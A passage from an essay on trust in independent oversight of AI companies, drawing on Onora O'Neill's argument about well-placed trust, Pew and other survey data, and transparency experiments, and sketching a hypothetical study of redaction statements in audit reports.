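An arrangement could meet all five of these conditions for legitimacy and still employ overseers who miss obvious problems. Some conditions are also more urgent than others. In an emergency, an overseer might reasonably delay a notice for a few weeks. Lacking the power to compel access is more serious, because a company is most likely to refuse access when it has something to hide.

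### O'Neill on trust and transparency

Meeting the conditions would not guarantee trust either. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that more transparency does not by itself produce more trust. In a passage quoted by Mokrosinska, she summarises the usual case for openness: "Publicity is taken to deter corruption and poor performance". But she thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and an organisation can publish a great deal and still mislead people. Large amounts of information can also leave readers more confused about whom to believe.

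O'Neill thinks the aim should be well-placed trust, which means trusting people who are honest, competent and reliable, and distrusting those who aren't. To tell who deserves trust, people need evidence they can assess, and preferably a chance to ask questions and check the answers. A 300-page system card may not help someone who can't tell a hard test from an easy one. A short statement from METR that a company's survey was too small to show much could be more useful, because the reader can understand the criticism.

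Openness can also change what people write down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that civil servants who know about freedom of information laws may talk through awkward matters instead of putting them in writing. AI companies could respond to disclosure rules similarly, which would leave even a confidential auditor with fewer records to examine.

O'Neill's argument that well-placed trust depends on being able to check poses a problem for secret oversight, because the public cannot see the evidence. People can still check other things, such as whether the overseer has ever criticised the company, who pays the overseer, whether its earlier predictions came true, and whether independent experts who saw the same material agreed. These checks do not replace the evidence, but together they give people more information than a company's assurance does.

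### Surveys and experiments

Surveys already showed low confidence in both companies and governments before the incidents of 2026. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, in an August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among 1,013 AI experts surveyed separately, the figures were 55% and 53%. Replacing a company's assurances with a government's would therefore not reassure many people.

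Independent checking may earn more trust. For *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed about 17,000 people in 17 countries. Three-quarters said they would be more willing to trust AI systems if there were safeguards such as an independent review board. But endorsing a safeguard in a survey is easy, and the question did not cover reviewers who keep most of their evidence secret.

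Experiments on transparency give mixed results. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, in *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), compared people in the Netherlands and South Korea and found that openness had weak and sometimes negative effects on trust. People's existing expectations of government probably matter, since Dutch and Korean readers can take the same document quite differently.

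René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) comes closer to AI. In an online course, 103 students received grades that an algorithm had calculated from other students' marks. Some saw only the grade, some also got an explanation of the method, and some got the explanation along with the original marks and how the algorithm had adjusted them. Among students who saw only the grade, those who scored lower than they expected trusted the system less. The explanation prevented this loss of trust, but not when students also saw the detailed marks. For students who got roughly the grade they expected, the amount of information made little difference to their trust.

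The result suggests that a clear account of how an overseer reached its conclusion could help more than raw data, at least for readers who aren't specialists, though specialists still need the data. A study of 103 students is too little evidence to conclude that AI companies should publish less. A disappointing grade matters much less than a dangerous model, and the detailed marks may have given some students good reason for distrust.

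There seems to be no good evidence on the arrangements AI companies now use. Nobody appears to have tested whether a redaction statement makes readers more or less trusting, whether they care if the company can dismiss its evaluator, or whether they trust a cleared auditor more than a government agency.

An experiment could give people two audit reports, one based on thorough work and one on a careless check. Half the readers would also get a statement of what each company had removed and how much the conclusion depended on it. Suppose 50% of readers trusted each report without the statements, but with them, 50% trusted the thorough report and only 30% trusted the careless one. Average trust would have fallen from 50% to 40%, but the statements would have succeeded by O'Neill's standard because readers could now tell which auditor deserved their trust.
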